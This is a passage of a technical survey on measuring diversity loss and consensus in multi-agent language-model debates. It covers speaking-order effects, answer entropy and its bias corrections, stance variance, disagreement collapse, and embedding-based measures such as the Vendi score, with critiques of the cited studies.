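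Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, solved this by collecting each model's answer separately before the debate. They grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, and tested ten such combinations on four benchmarks. They then looked at debates where the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the group ended on one side's answer. The stronger model's answer won 79.8 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 58.8 per cent when it spoke last. The stronger model is right more often, which raises both figures, but the 21-point difference compares the same models on the same questions. Accuracy was also higher when the stronger model spoke first, at 68.8 per cent against 66.4 per cent.

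Order effects do not always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates among a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. On three topics, including abortion and climate change, the agents' early statements leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Measuring influence only in the first round would have exaggerated the effect of speaking order.

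Position also matters in simultaneous debates, because each prompt lists the peers' replies in some order. Xu and colleagues found an advantage for speaking first, but they cite an experiment in which replies placed later in the prompt had more influence. Shuffling the list for every prompt, and rotating the speaking order when agents take turns, spreads these advantages evenly across the matrix's rows.

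The prompt given to an agent can change its row in the matrix as much as its position does. Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last, which raised its influence from 58.8 to 68.4 per cent and the group's accuracy from 66.4 to 68.1 per cent. When they also made the two weaker agents more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further, to 71.4 per cent, but accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent.

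## Tracking the spread of answers over rounds

A persuasion matrix shows which agents adopt whose answers, but not how many different answers are left. The spread of answers matters most when developers use a group as a set of independent checks, because five agents that always agree provide little more information than one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends entropy and disagreement rates as signals that a group may share blind spots.

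### Answer entropy

Let $p_{k,t}$ be the share of agents that give answer $k$ in round $t$. The answer entropy of that round is

$$H_t = -\sum_k p_{k,t} \log_2 p_{k,t},$$

where answers that nobody gives contribute nothing. It is zero when all agents agree, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more answers. In round 0 of the log, 40 per cent of the agents answer 12, 40 per cent answer 15 and 20 per cent answer 18, so

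$$H_0 = -(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.52 \text{ bits}.$$

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally popular answers that would produce the same entropy. A simpler measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of agent pairs whose answers differ.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Solo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
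| Answers | 12, 12, 15, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 15, 15, 15 | all 15 | 12, 15, 15, 15, 18 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 80% | 40% | 0% | 70% |

Between rounds 0 and 1, the entropy of the group's answers falls by 0.80 bits. When the same agents answer again alone, it falls by 0.15 bits, so the loss beyond solo is 0.65 bits. This equals the solo entropy at round 1 minus the group entropy, $1.37 - 0.72$, because both runs start from the same round-0 answers. If the solo run had its own first answers, any difference between the starting points would affect the result. By round 2, the loss beyond solo has grown to 1.37 bits.

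Entropy and pairwise disagreement usually rise and fall together, but they can rank groups differently. Ten agents split five to five have an entropy of 1 bit and disagree in 56 per cent of pairs. If seven agree and the other three each give a different answer, the entropy is higher, at 1.36 bits, but only 53 per cent of pairs disagree. Entropy gives more weight to rare answers, so it suits a study of whether minority views survive. Pairwise disagreement better shows how often two agents would contradict each other.

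Some researchers divide entropy by its maximum to compare questions with different numbers of options. This can make identical votes look different. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, end a debate among $n$ agents once its entropy falls below

$$\theta = H_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-0.14n}\right),$$

where $H_{\max}$ is the entropy of an even spread over all the options. With three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69 bits. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. With ten options the threshold is 1.14 bits, and the same split ends the debate, even if no agent ever considered the six extra options. Three agents can't produce more than 1.58 bits however many options there are, so comparisons between group sizes have a similar problem.

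Bilgin and colleagues also compute entropy over valid answers only. This is reasonable, but a round with three matching answers and two unreadable replies has an entropy of zero. Published entropy curves should therefore include the number of readable answers in each round.

### Estimating entropy from five answers

The entropy of 1.52 bits exactly describes the variety in these five agents' answers, but it is a biased estimate of how varied the model's answers would be over many attempts. Small samples tend to miss rare answers, which makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains that, because entropy is a concave function, its average over random samples is lower than its value for the true distribution.

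With five agents the bias is large. A model that gives three answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent has an entropy of 1.16 bits. The rarest answer is missing from 59 per cent of samples of five, and the average entropy across all samples of that size is only 0.83 bits. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms the same kind of underestimate in small samples of real language-model answers.

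The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction. If $K$ different answers appear among $N$ agents, the corrected estimate in bits is

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}.$$

For five agents, this correction adds 0.14 bits for each distinct answer after the first. It raises the log's entropy from 1.52 to 1.81 bits in round 0 and from 0.72 to 0.87 bits in round 1, but leaves it at zero in round 2.

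The correction is rough here, partly because it is only the leading term of a formula for large samples. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes that Miller's original version assumes a known number of possible answers, whereas the common version uses the number observed, which is too low whenever the sample has missed some. In the example with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the correction adds 0.16 bits on average, less than half of the missing 0.33. It can also overshoot. When five agents split three to two on a yes-or-no question, the corrected entropy is 1.12 bits, above the maximum of 1 bit for two options.

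Other corrections give different results. The coverage-adjusted estimator described in *SENECA* (2026) uses the share of answers that appear only once to estimate how much of the distribution the sample has missed. For round 0 it gives 1.96 bits. The jackknife recomputes the entropy with each answer left out in turn and gives 2.01 bits. *Berry-Esseen bounds for estimators of entropy and diversity indices on countable alphabets* (2026) covers both the jackknife and Miller–Madow. Five answers are too few to tell which estimate is closest to the true entropy. In an extreme case from *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the Miller–Madow correction to an information measure averaged 3.7 bits for thinly spread samples and made the corrected values negative.

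The bias can remain when two rounds are compared. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which also uses five replies at each step, points out that the correction leaves a difference in entropy unchanged only if the number of distinct answers stays the same. That number normally falls during a discussion, so the correction increases the estimated drop in entropy. In round 1 of the log, it raises the loss beyond solo from 0.65 to 0.79 bits. All these corrections also assume independent draws, but replies are no longer independent once agents have read one another's.

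For small groups, it is therefore safer to report the uncorrected entropy as a description and to add pairwise disagreement. Pairwise disagreement does not have this bias when the agents are independent copies of one model, as in round 0. Using more questions makes the average of either measure more precise but does not remove the bias from entropy.

### Which answer wins, and on which questions

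Entropy does not show which answer is gaining support. If the 12s and 15s in the log were swapped, the group would converge on the correct answer instead of a wrong one, but entropy would still fall from 1.52 to 0.72 to 0. Both outcomes occurred in the debates that Li and colleagues ran, where Llama panels lost 8.46 per cent of the correct majorities they started with. A plot of entropy by round therefore needs a second line for the share of agents that are correct.

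Averaging entropy over questions also hides how groups split on individual questions. A mean of about 0.72 bits could come from groups that split four to one on every question, which means they have nearly settled. It could also come from groups that are unanimous on a quarter of the questions and split three to two, almost evenly, on the rest. Reporting the share of questions with each kind of split avoids the ambiguity, and with five agents there are only seven possible splits.

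Separating questions by their starting entropy can also show where discussion helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) did this for debates on questions that require combining several facts. Debate corrected errors at a similar rate at all levels of starting entropy, but its corrections outnumbered the errors it introduced only when the entropy was above 1 bit, which with three answers means that all three were different. The paper treats this pattern as exploratory because some of the counts are tiny.

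How much diversity agents lose also depends on how much they start with. On hard arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus*, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered first-round consensus from 58.4 to 49.5 per cent. By the third round, consensus had reached 83.5 and 82.5 per cent respectively. The agents at the higher temperature therefore lost more diversity, with no gain in accuracy. Reporting only the loss would make the higher temperature look worse, while reporting only the final round would make the two settings look the same.

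Discussion doesn't always reduce the spread of answers. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), the share of questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4 to 15.2 per cent after one round of debate. When agents had to name a ground for each claim, the share stayed at 0.4 per cent. Anyone who finds a rise like this should first check for missing answers, since a group of three also has no majority when two replies are unreadable.

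### Randomness within agents and differences between them

The same entropy can come from agents that are each unsure or from agents that are each certain of a different answer. To separate the two, let $p_i(k)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives answer $k$ if it replies repeatedly to the same prompt, and let $\bar p(k)$ be the average of these probabilities over all $N$ agents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one agent's distribution is from the average:

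$$D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_k p_i(k)\log_2\frac{p_i(k)}{\bar p(k)} = -H(p_i) - \sum_k p_i(k)\log_2 \bar p(k).$$

Averaging over the agents turns $p_i(k)$ in the last sum into $\bar p(k)$, so that term becomes the entropy of the average distribution, $H(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{randomness within agents}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{divergence between agents}}.$$

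The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, extended to any number of distributions. Roy used the two-distribution form to compare a skeptic's beliefs before and after an argument.

Suppose five copies of a model each answer A, B or C with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The group's entropy is 1.16 bits, all of it from randomness within agents. After a discussion, three of them always answer A and two always answer B. The entropy is now 0.97 bits, all of it from divergence between agents. The entropy curve alone would show a slight drop but not this change in its source.

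Measuring the two terms requires several replies from each agent. With only one reply, each agent appears certain of its answer, so the first term is zero and the formula assigns the whole spread to divergence. For round 0 of the log, this would give 1.52 bits of divergence between agents, although the true figure is zero if the five agents are copies of one model with the same prompt. In later rounds, the experimenter has to freeze the transcript and sample each agent's next reply many times. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to groups of models that answer questions about images, and draws ten samples from each model.

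Even then the split is biased, because each agent's entropy is estimated from fewer samples than the group's. If five identical agents with the probabilities above were sampled five times each, the measured divergence would average about 0.27 bits, although the true divergence is zero. Shuffling the replies among the agents and recomputing the divergence shows how much of it could be due to chance.

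Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, add the same two terms, randomness and divergence, and name the four combinations of high and low values. High divergence with low randomness means the models are "confident but disagree". When all models have equal weight, the total is the entropy of the pooled answers. In their test on 200 trivia questions with three small models, the total separated right from wrong answers better than either term alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77, against 0.67 for randomness and 0.72 for divergence. Yu and colleagues also found that the group's total entropy was the better warning of errors among small models, but divergence was better among commercial models. They caution that low divergence doesn't mean an answer is right, since all the models can favour the same mistake.

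High divergence is also ambiguous. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, argues that agents may differ because their prompts differ, they lack context, or they rank values differently, in addition to the common explanation that they lack knowledge better models would have.

### Opinions on an ordered scale

Entropy ignores the order of the options. A group split between "moderately for" and "strongly for" has the same entropy as one split between "strongly against" and "strongly for", although the first group nearly agrees. When answers have an order, variance is the more natural measure. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), for example, measures consensus by how much the variance of agents' numerical forecasts falls between the first and last rounds.

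For opinions, Fadel and colleagues place each agent's stance $x_{i,t}$ on a scale from −1 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly for). Stance variance and extremity are

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_{i,t} - \bar x_t)^2, \qquad E_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_{i,t}|,$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the group's average stance. Variance is zero when all agents hold the same stance and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of them stand at each end. Extremity is the average distance from neutral.

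Neither variance nor extremity is enough alone. A group that compromises on neutral and a group that unanimously adopts "strongly for" both have zero variance, but their extremities are 0 and 1. Two opposed camps at the ends of the scale also have an extremity of 1, but their variance is 1. Fadel and colleagues therefore report both measures, along with how far the group's average is from neutral and how many agents are on each side.

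### Twenty-five agents and four contested topics

Fadel and colleagues asked how much diversity a group loses beyond what its members lose alone. All 25 agents in a group ran on the same open model, either Llama 3.1, Mistral or Qwen2.5, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The topics were abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether politics should move to the left. The agents played people such as nurses, factory workers and retirees, and their assigned stances were balanced between the two sides. Thirteen were also told in one sentence that they were more likely to believe information that supported their views.

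Each discussion lasted ten rounds, counting the first statements as round 1. In the group runs, agents were connected in one of three networks. They read the reasoning of everyone else, of about six others in a "small-world" network (neighbours plus a few long-distance links), or of six or seven others in a network with two dense blocks. Three models, four topics and three random seeds gave 36 combinations. Each combination had one solo run and one group run on each network, all starting from the same first-round statements, for a total of 36 solo runs and 108 group runs.

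The table shows the average percentage of stance variance lost between the first and tenth rounds.

| Condition | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36 | 51 | 44 | 44 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 89 | 98 | 71 | 86 |
| Small world | 76 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| Two blocks | 86 | 92 | 69 | 82 |

In 98 of the 108 group runs, the variance ended lower than in the matching solo run. Variance was 0.57 in the first round, and it fell by an average of 0.21 more in the group runs than in the solo runs (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.26). About half of the loss in the group runs also occurred when the agents worked alone, and without the solo runs one would have attributed that half to discussion too.

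How much more variance groups lose than solo agents depends on how much the solo agents keep. When all agents read one another, this extra loss was largest for Llama, at 0.36, compared with 0.26 for Mistral. But Mistral's solo runs ended with a variance of only 0.27, so its groups lost 96 per cent of the variance left in the solo runs, compared with 84 per cent for Llama and 48 per cent for Qwen.

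Solo and group runs also lost variance at different times. Alone, the agents' variance fell from 0.57 to 0.32 in one step, then stayed level. Part of this drop may come from the prompts, because only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance. In the groups, 62 to 69 per cent of the total fall had occurred by the second round. Fadel and colleagues take this as a reason to collect judgments before agents interact. By the same figures, however, the groups' variance was only about 0.02 to 0.06 below that of the solo runs after one exchange, so most of the early fall would have happened without interaction, and most of the groups' extra loss built up in later rounds.

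The groups tended to become more extreme rather than compromise. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents were at the same end of the scale. Average extremity rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups but fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. If agents had averaged the opinions they read, a balanced group would have drifted towards neutral. Something in the exchange made them more extreme, but it cannot be identified with this design. The scorer's bias towards extreme labels is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same scorer rated the solo texts, and their extremity fell.

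A group's end state was hard to predict from its model, topic and network. All three seeds led to the same type of ending in only 8 of the 36 combinations. Small-world groups kept more variance than groups in which everyone read everyone, but their agents also had far fewer neighbours, and the difference was significant only with the scorer's labels. Ten groups kept at least as much variance as their solo runs, and six of these discussed elections. Chance or scoring error could explain four of the ten, which were close to the solo result.

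Fadel and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompts. The most effective removed names, merged near-duplicate arguments and asked each agent twice, with the two sides in opposite order. An agent's stance changed only if both answers moved in the same direction, and an agent that had stopped changing sometimes had to answer a devil's advocate. Average final variance rose from 0.11 to 0.23, and only 5 of 108 groups ended entirely on one side, but variance had still halved by the last round in 91 runs. A rule that blocks many changes will preserve variance even if the agents don't weigh the arguments any better. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments.

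The main limits are the small models and the assigned personas. An agent told to play an accountant who leans against a policy may give up that stance more easily than one it formed itself. Members of Qian's committees rarely changed their chosen option. Those committees used larger and newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, and let them form their own opinions. For two of the models, Qian could also measure the probability the model gave to an agent's current option. It stayed close to 100 per cent and moved by at most 3 points in a turn, even after a peer objected. In such a committee, the spread of chosen options would hardly change. Qian's committees had only two or three members and shorter discussions, so the two results don't show that larger models resist group pressure in general. Still, the difference between them makes it unsafe to apply the 70 to 86 per cent losses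 to current models without new measurements.

### Disagreement collapse and accuracy

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether a group that stops disagreeing has settled on it. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, checked this in five-round debates among agents that all ran Qwen3-32B, all ran Llama 3.3 70B, or were a mix of the two. They start from questions on which the agents disagree and at least one is right. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of these questions on which the agents do not all agree on the correct answer by the end of the debate.

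The rate counts groups that unanimously adopt an error as well as groups that still disagree at the end, so despite its name it does not measure how far disagreement falls. The five-agent log would count as a collapse in round 2, when entropy is zero, and also in round 1, when agent 1 still holds the correct answer. Yao and colleagues report no entropy, so their rate can't be used as evidence of lost diversity without a separate count of persistent disagreements.

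The table compares the debates with the best single model in each group. All figures are percentages.

| Agents | MMLU-Pro: single | Debate | Collapse | CommonsenseQA: single | Debate | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
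| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 49.4 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 51.6 |

Pairs of agents were less accurate than single agents in five of six comparisons, but groups of three were more accurate in six of eight, by as much as 6.5 points. Yao and colleagues' summary, that groups are less accurate than single agents, therefore holds mainly for pairs. The lower collapse rates of the larger groups are also partly a result of group size. When two agents disagree, at most one is right, whereas among three the correct answer may already have a majority.

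To link collapse to excessive agreement, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed its peers. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. That correlation is partly circular, because the rating instructions treat changing a response to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of echoing. The ratings rose in later rounds, which is consistent with Wynn and colleagues' finding that accuracy declined during many debates, including some where the stronger models were in the majority.

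A more direct test varied the agents' instructions in eight steps, from a "troublemaker" told to put accuracy before agreement to a "peacemaker" told to please the others. Pairs of Qwen agents were least accurate on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, scoring 82.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for the best of the 45 combinations. This fits the idea that easy agreement lowers accuracy, but much of the 1.9-point gap between the best and worst of 45 results could be due to chance. Mixed Qwen and Llama pairs varied somewhat more, from 79.0 to 82.1 per cent, and did best when both agents were troublemakers.

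## Measuring diversity when there is no fixed list of answers

Computing answer entropy requires knowing when two agents have given the same answer. Two stories or research proposals almost never match word for word, so counting each as a separate answer would give any group the maximum entropy. Researchers instead measure how similar such texts are.

### From texts to similarities

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of texts $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$:

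$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $n$ texts, the mean pairwise similarity is

$$\bar s = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij},$$

and the mean pairwise distance is $1-\bar s$.

This average is easy to compute, but Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that it becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Suppose a large collection consists of equal-sized groups of identical texts, and texts from different groups are unrelated. Going from two groups to four, or from eight to sixteen, doubles the Vendi Score, but the mean distance rises from 0.50 to 0.75 in the first case and only from 0.88 to 0.94 in the second.

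### The Vendi score

The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct texts. To compute it, put the similarities in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ describe how the texts are spread over independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of the answer shares in the entropy formula:

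$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

For three texts that are all alike, and for three that are all unrelated, the matrices are

$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{K}{3} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If three texts are all alike, the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0, so the entropy is 0 and $V = e^0 = 1$. If all three are unrelated, each eigenvalue is $\tfrac13$, so the entropy is $\ln 3$ and $V = 3$. If two are alike and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac13$ and 0, and $V$ is 1.89.

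The Vendi score equals the effective number of answers when matching answers have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0. That number was 2.9 in round 0 of the five-agent log.

The score cannot exceed the number of texts, $n$, so comparisons need sets of equal size. Dividing by $n$ does not fully solve this, because the lowest possible value is then 0.1 for ten texts and 0.05 for twenty. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of variants, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates.

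Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They tested whether each measure responded to the number of groups in a collection, how evenly items were spread over the groups, and how far apart the groups were. Mean pairwise distance was the most widely used measure, but several others beat it on all three tests. Their collections had 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for a group of five agents.

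### Variety of words, of meaning and between discussions

A group can keep rewording the same idea. Researchers usually measure variety of wording by counting distinct words or word sequences. Longer texts contain more of these, so the count must be corrected for length. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) divides the count by the number expected in a text of that length.

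Variety of meaning within a discussion compares texts from one session, such as the agents' messages in a single round. Variety between discussions compares the results of separate sessions that started from the same prompt. If fifty groups each agree on one idea, but every group picks a different one, there is no variety within the groups at the end and a great deal between them. If every group considers the same five ideas, there is variety within each group but none between them. Variety within a discussion matters for a single brainstorming session, while variety between discussions matters when collecting one proposal from each of fifty sessions.

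Distance from the starting point is another separate quantity, because agents who all move together to a new subject end up far from where they began but no further from each other.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds. The agents had no task and were prompted to do whatever they wanted. The study covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs each.

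Vocabulary kept growing, as a running total of distinct words generally does. By round 500, the average run had used 3,572 different words, compared with the 3,382 expected from drawing words at random with each run's own word frequencies. New words fell from 4.7 per 100 words in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 in the last 200, but the later rate was still twice that expected from random draws.

To track changes in meaning, Kong and colleagues embedded each block of ten rounds as one text. The last 500 rounds were at an average distance of only 0.19 from the first ten, and the distance had stopped growing. They call this measure within-run semantic diversity, but it measures distance from the start of the run. The plateau therefore means that the conversations stopped moving further from where they began, which could happen even if the messages stayed just as varied.

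Two other measures are better evidence of narrowing. The average Vendi score of repeated samples of ten short pieces of text fell from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last third. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block, estimated with a topic model that uses only word counts, fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The conversations became narrower, but "collapse" is a strong word for the change in the Vendi score.

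Interaction between the agents may not have caused this pattern. When a single agent wrote alone with its own memory, its distance from the start also rose early and then grew more slowly. Thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing models and explicitly asking for new topics, did not reliably broaden the conversations.

Kong and colleagues compared human replies to six Reddit questions with an equal length of model conversation. Twenty pieces of human text had an average Vendi score of 11.2, versus 5.0 for the models. The human threads had many more contributors, and adjusting for that reduced the gap by about a quarter.

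The measures can mislead at extreme settings. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied its vocabulary by 36, but the distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Much of the text had become gibberish, which the embedding model apparently placed in one small region. Training another model to be more diverse raised the distance between runs by 0.26, because each run repeated its own nonsense. Interpreting either result requires reading the transcripts.

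### Group size, rounds and who reads whom

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied groups that discuss a machine-learning topic and then write one research proposal. Most groups consisted of copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each setting had 20 topics and 50 separate sessions per topic. The Vendi scores below are calculated across the 50 proposals on each topic and then averaged over topics, so they measure variety between discussions.

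Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the average score from 3.09 to 3.32, with gains on 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents, and they interpret the fall in this ratio from 1.03 to 0.47 as growing overlap between agents. But each session produces one proposal regardless of group size, so the score is not a sum of the agents' contributions. The ratio would have fallen to 0.44 even if the extra agents had made no difference.

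Over the rounds, the ideas within a session became more varied, spreading out around an average position that stabilized. The opposite happened to the stances in the 25-agent groups of Fadel and colleagues. The difference may be that agents developing a proposal have a reason to add new material.

The results on who reads whom are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusions. In one arrangement, every agent read the whole conversation, while in the other, the agents first wrote without seeing one another's text and then discussed.

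| Agents | Everyone reads everything | Separate writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 as experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication speeds up convergence and that writing separately protects diversity. In these comparisons, however, separate writing made proposals less varied or made almost no difference, although it did increase variety at the start of a session. A possible explanation for the lower variety is that copies of a model writing alone start with the same few ideas in every session, whereas conversations can develop differently. The arrangements also differed in that the leader sat out two of the discussion rounds after the separate writing.

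It is safer to compare scores within one of the paper's tables than across tables. The basic three-agent group scores 3.09 in one table, but the differences listed in another imply a score of about 1.66.

### Rationales before any discussion

Agents can produce similar rationales before any discussion. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different roles: a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each wrote a short rationale for 100 school maths problems without seeing the others' work. The mean pairwise similarity between their rationales was 0.888.

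Patel also reports an effective rank of 2.17 out of 3 and concludes that such a committee provides about as much diversity as two independent agents. That conclusion depends partly on the formula. Effective rank resembles the Vendi score but uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are more even and so give a higher result. Three texts that each have a similarity of 0.888 to the other two have a Vendi score of about 1.37.

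The word "collapse" is also debatable here, because the agents were not more diverse earlier. Three correct solutions to the same problem will share the problem's names and numbers, and most of their steps will be the same. Without the similarity between rationales for different problems as a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.888 similarity comes from the model and how much from the question.

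The vectors can also be made more diverse without changing the texts. Patel rotated them until they were all at right angles to each other, which guarantees the maximum diversity score, and then gave more weight to the votes of agents with unusual vectors. Accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 87 per cent with weights from the original vectors. Repeating the experiment changed the results by one to three points and put the two methods only one point apart, so the rotation brought no clear benefit.

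### Embedding model, length, topic and repeated phrases

The conclusion can depend on the choice of embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human-written essays with a similar number written by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model designed to capture meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the language-model essays. With one designed to capture style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the language-model essays.

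Even two general-purpose embedding models give different values. Switching to a second model raised the similarity of Patel's rationales from 0.888 to 0.908. This change is larger than the rise to 0.904 on harder problems, which Patel interprets as worse collapse. When Chen and colleagues switched embedding models, their Vendi scores for five kinds of group fell by 22 to 32 per cent, but the ranking hardly changed. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy than absolute values. Because there are many embedding models to choose from, it also helps to fix the measures in advance, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) does.

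Text length also affects measured similarity, because a vector for a long text blends everything in it, and two long texts can look alike even if their sentences are quite different. When Kong and colleagues compared single messages with the first message of the same conversation, the models' messages stayed closer to it than Reddit comments did, by 0.33. Length accounted for 24 to 36 per cent of this gap. The safest approach is to cut all texts into pieces of equal length and sample the same number from each condition.

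A shared topic also raises similarity. In the 1,000-round conversations, messages on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.59, and those on different topics 0.32. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, proposals from the groups of simulated PhD students had a Vendi score of 8.08 when pooled across all 20 topics, but an average of 2.76 within a topic. A discussion that moves from several topics to one will therefore lose embedding diversity even if the agents disagree about the remaining topic as much as before.

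Agents in a discussion also quote one another. Chen and colleagues found replies that opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61 per cent of the sessions led by a senior agent. Replies in these groups were more similar to the leader's opening message (0.63) than replies in the student groups were to their first speaker's (0.44). But the average distance between replies and everything said earlier was nearly the same in both kinds of group (0.30 and 0.31). The similarity to the leader may reflect deference, or it may come partly from restating the assignment before adding something new. Recomputing the similarities without quotations and stock openings would help separate these explanations.

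### Calibrating the measure

A similarity of 0.888 means little until it is compared with the values that the same embedding model gives to texts whose relation is known. Two reference points are useful:

- Unrelated texts show how low the similarity normally gets. They should come from the same agents and have the same format and length, but answer different questions.
- Paraphrases show how high the similarity is when only the wording changes. Another model can write them, but someone should check that they preserve the content.

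If $s_{\text{unrel}}$ and $s_{\text{para}}$ are the average similarities of these two sets, the calibrated distance is

$$d = \frac{s_{\text{para}} - \bar s}{s_{\text{para}} - s_{\text{unrel}}}.$$

$d$ is 0 when the agents' texts are as alike as paraphrases and 1 when they are as different as unrelated texts. Suppose paraphrases of the maths rationales had a similarity of 0.95. If unrelated rationales had a similarity of 0.60, the agents' similarity of 0.888 would give a $d$ of 0.18, and the three agents would be close to repeating one another. If unrelated rationales had a similarity of 0.85, the same 0.888 would give a $d$ of 0.62, which would indicate substantial variety.

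Calibration does not separate the effect of discussion from changes that would happen anyway, so a solo run, in which several agents work separately, is still necessary. The difference in spread between the solo texts and the discussion texts is the free-text counterpart of loss beyond solo. The single agent that Kong and colleagues ran cannot provide this figure, because it has no other agents to be compared with. Variety between discussions needs its own baseline of repeated solo runs. It also needs more than a few repetitions, since going from three runs to six halved the standard error of Kong and colleagues' between-run measure.

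Human or model judges can check whether embedding distances correspond to differences in meaning. Kong and colleagues had two models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of ten-round blocks from the text alone. Pairs rated as more similar tended to have smaller embedding distances, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This supports using the distances for long stretches of conversation, but short rationales can differ in much finer ways.

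### Similar rationales with different answers

In the five-agent log, agent 1 subtracts a discount and gets 12, while agent 3 doesn't and gets 15. Their rationales could be identical apart from one line, so an embedding model would probably give them nearly the same vector. Two opposing opinions can also get similar vectors when they differ only by a "not" that reverses the conclusion.

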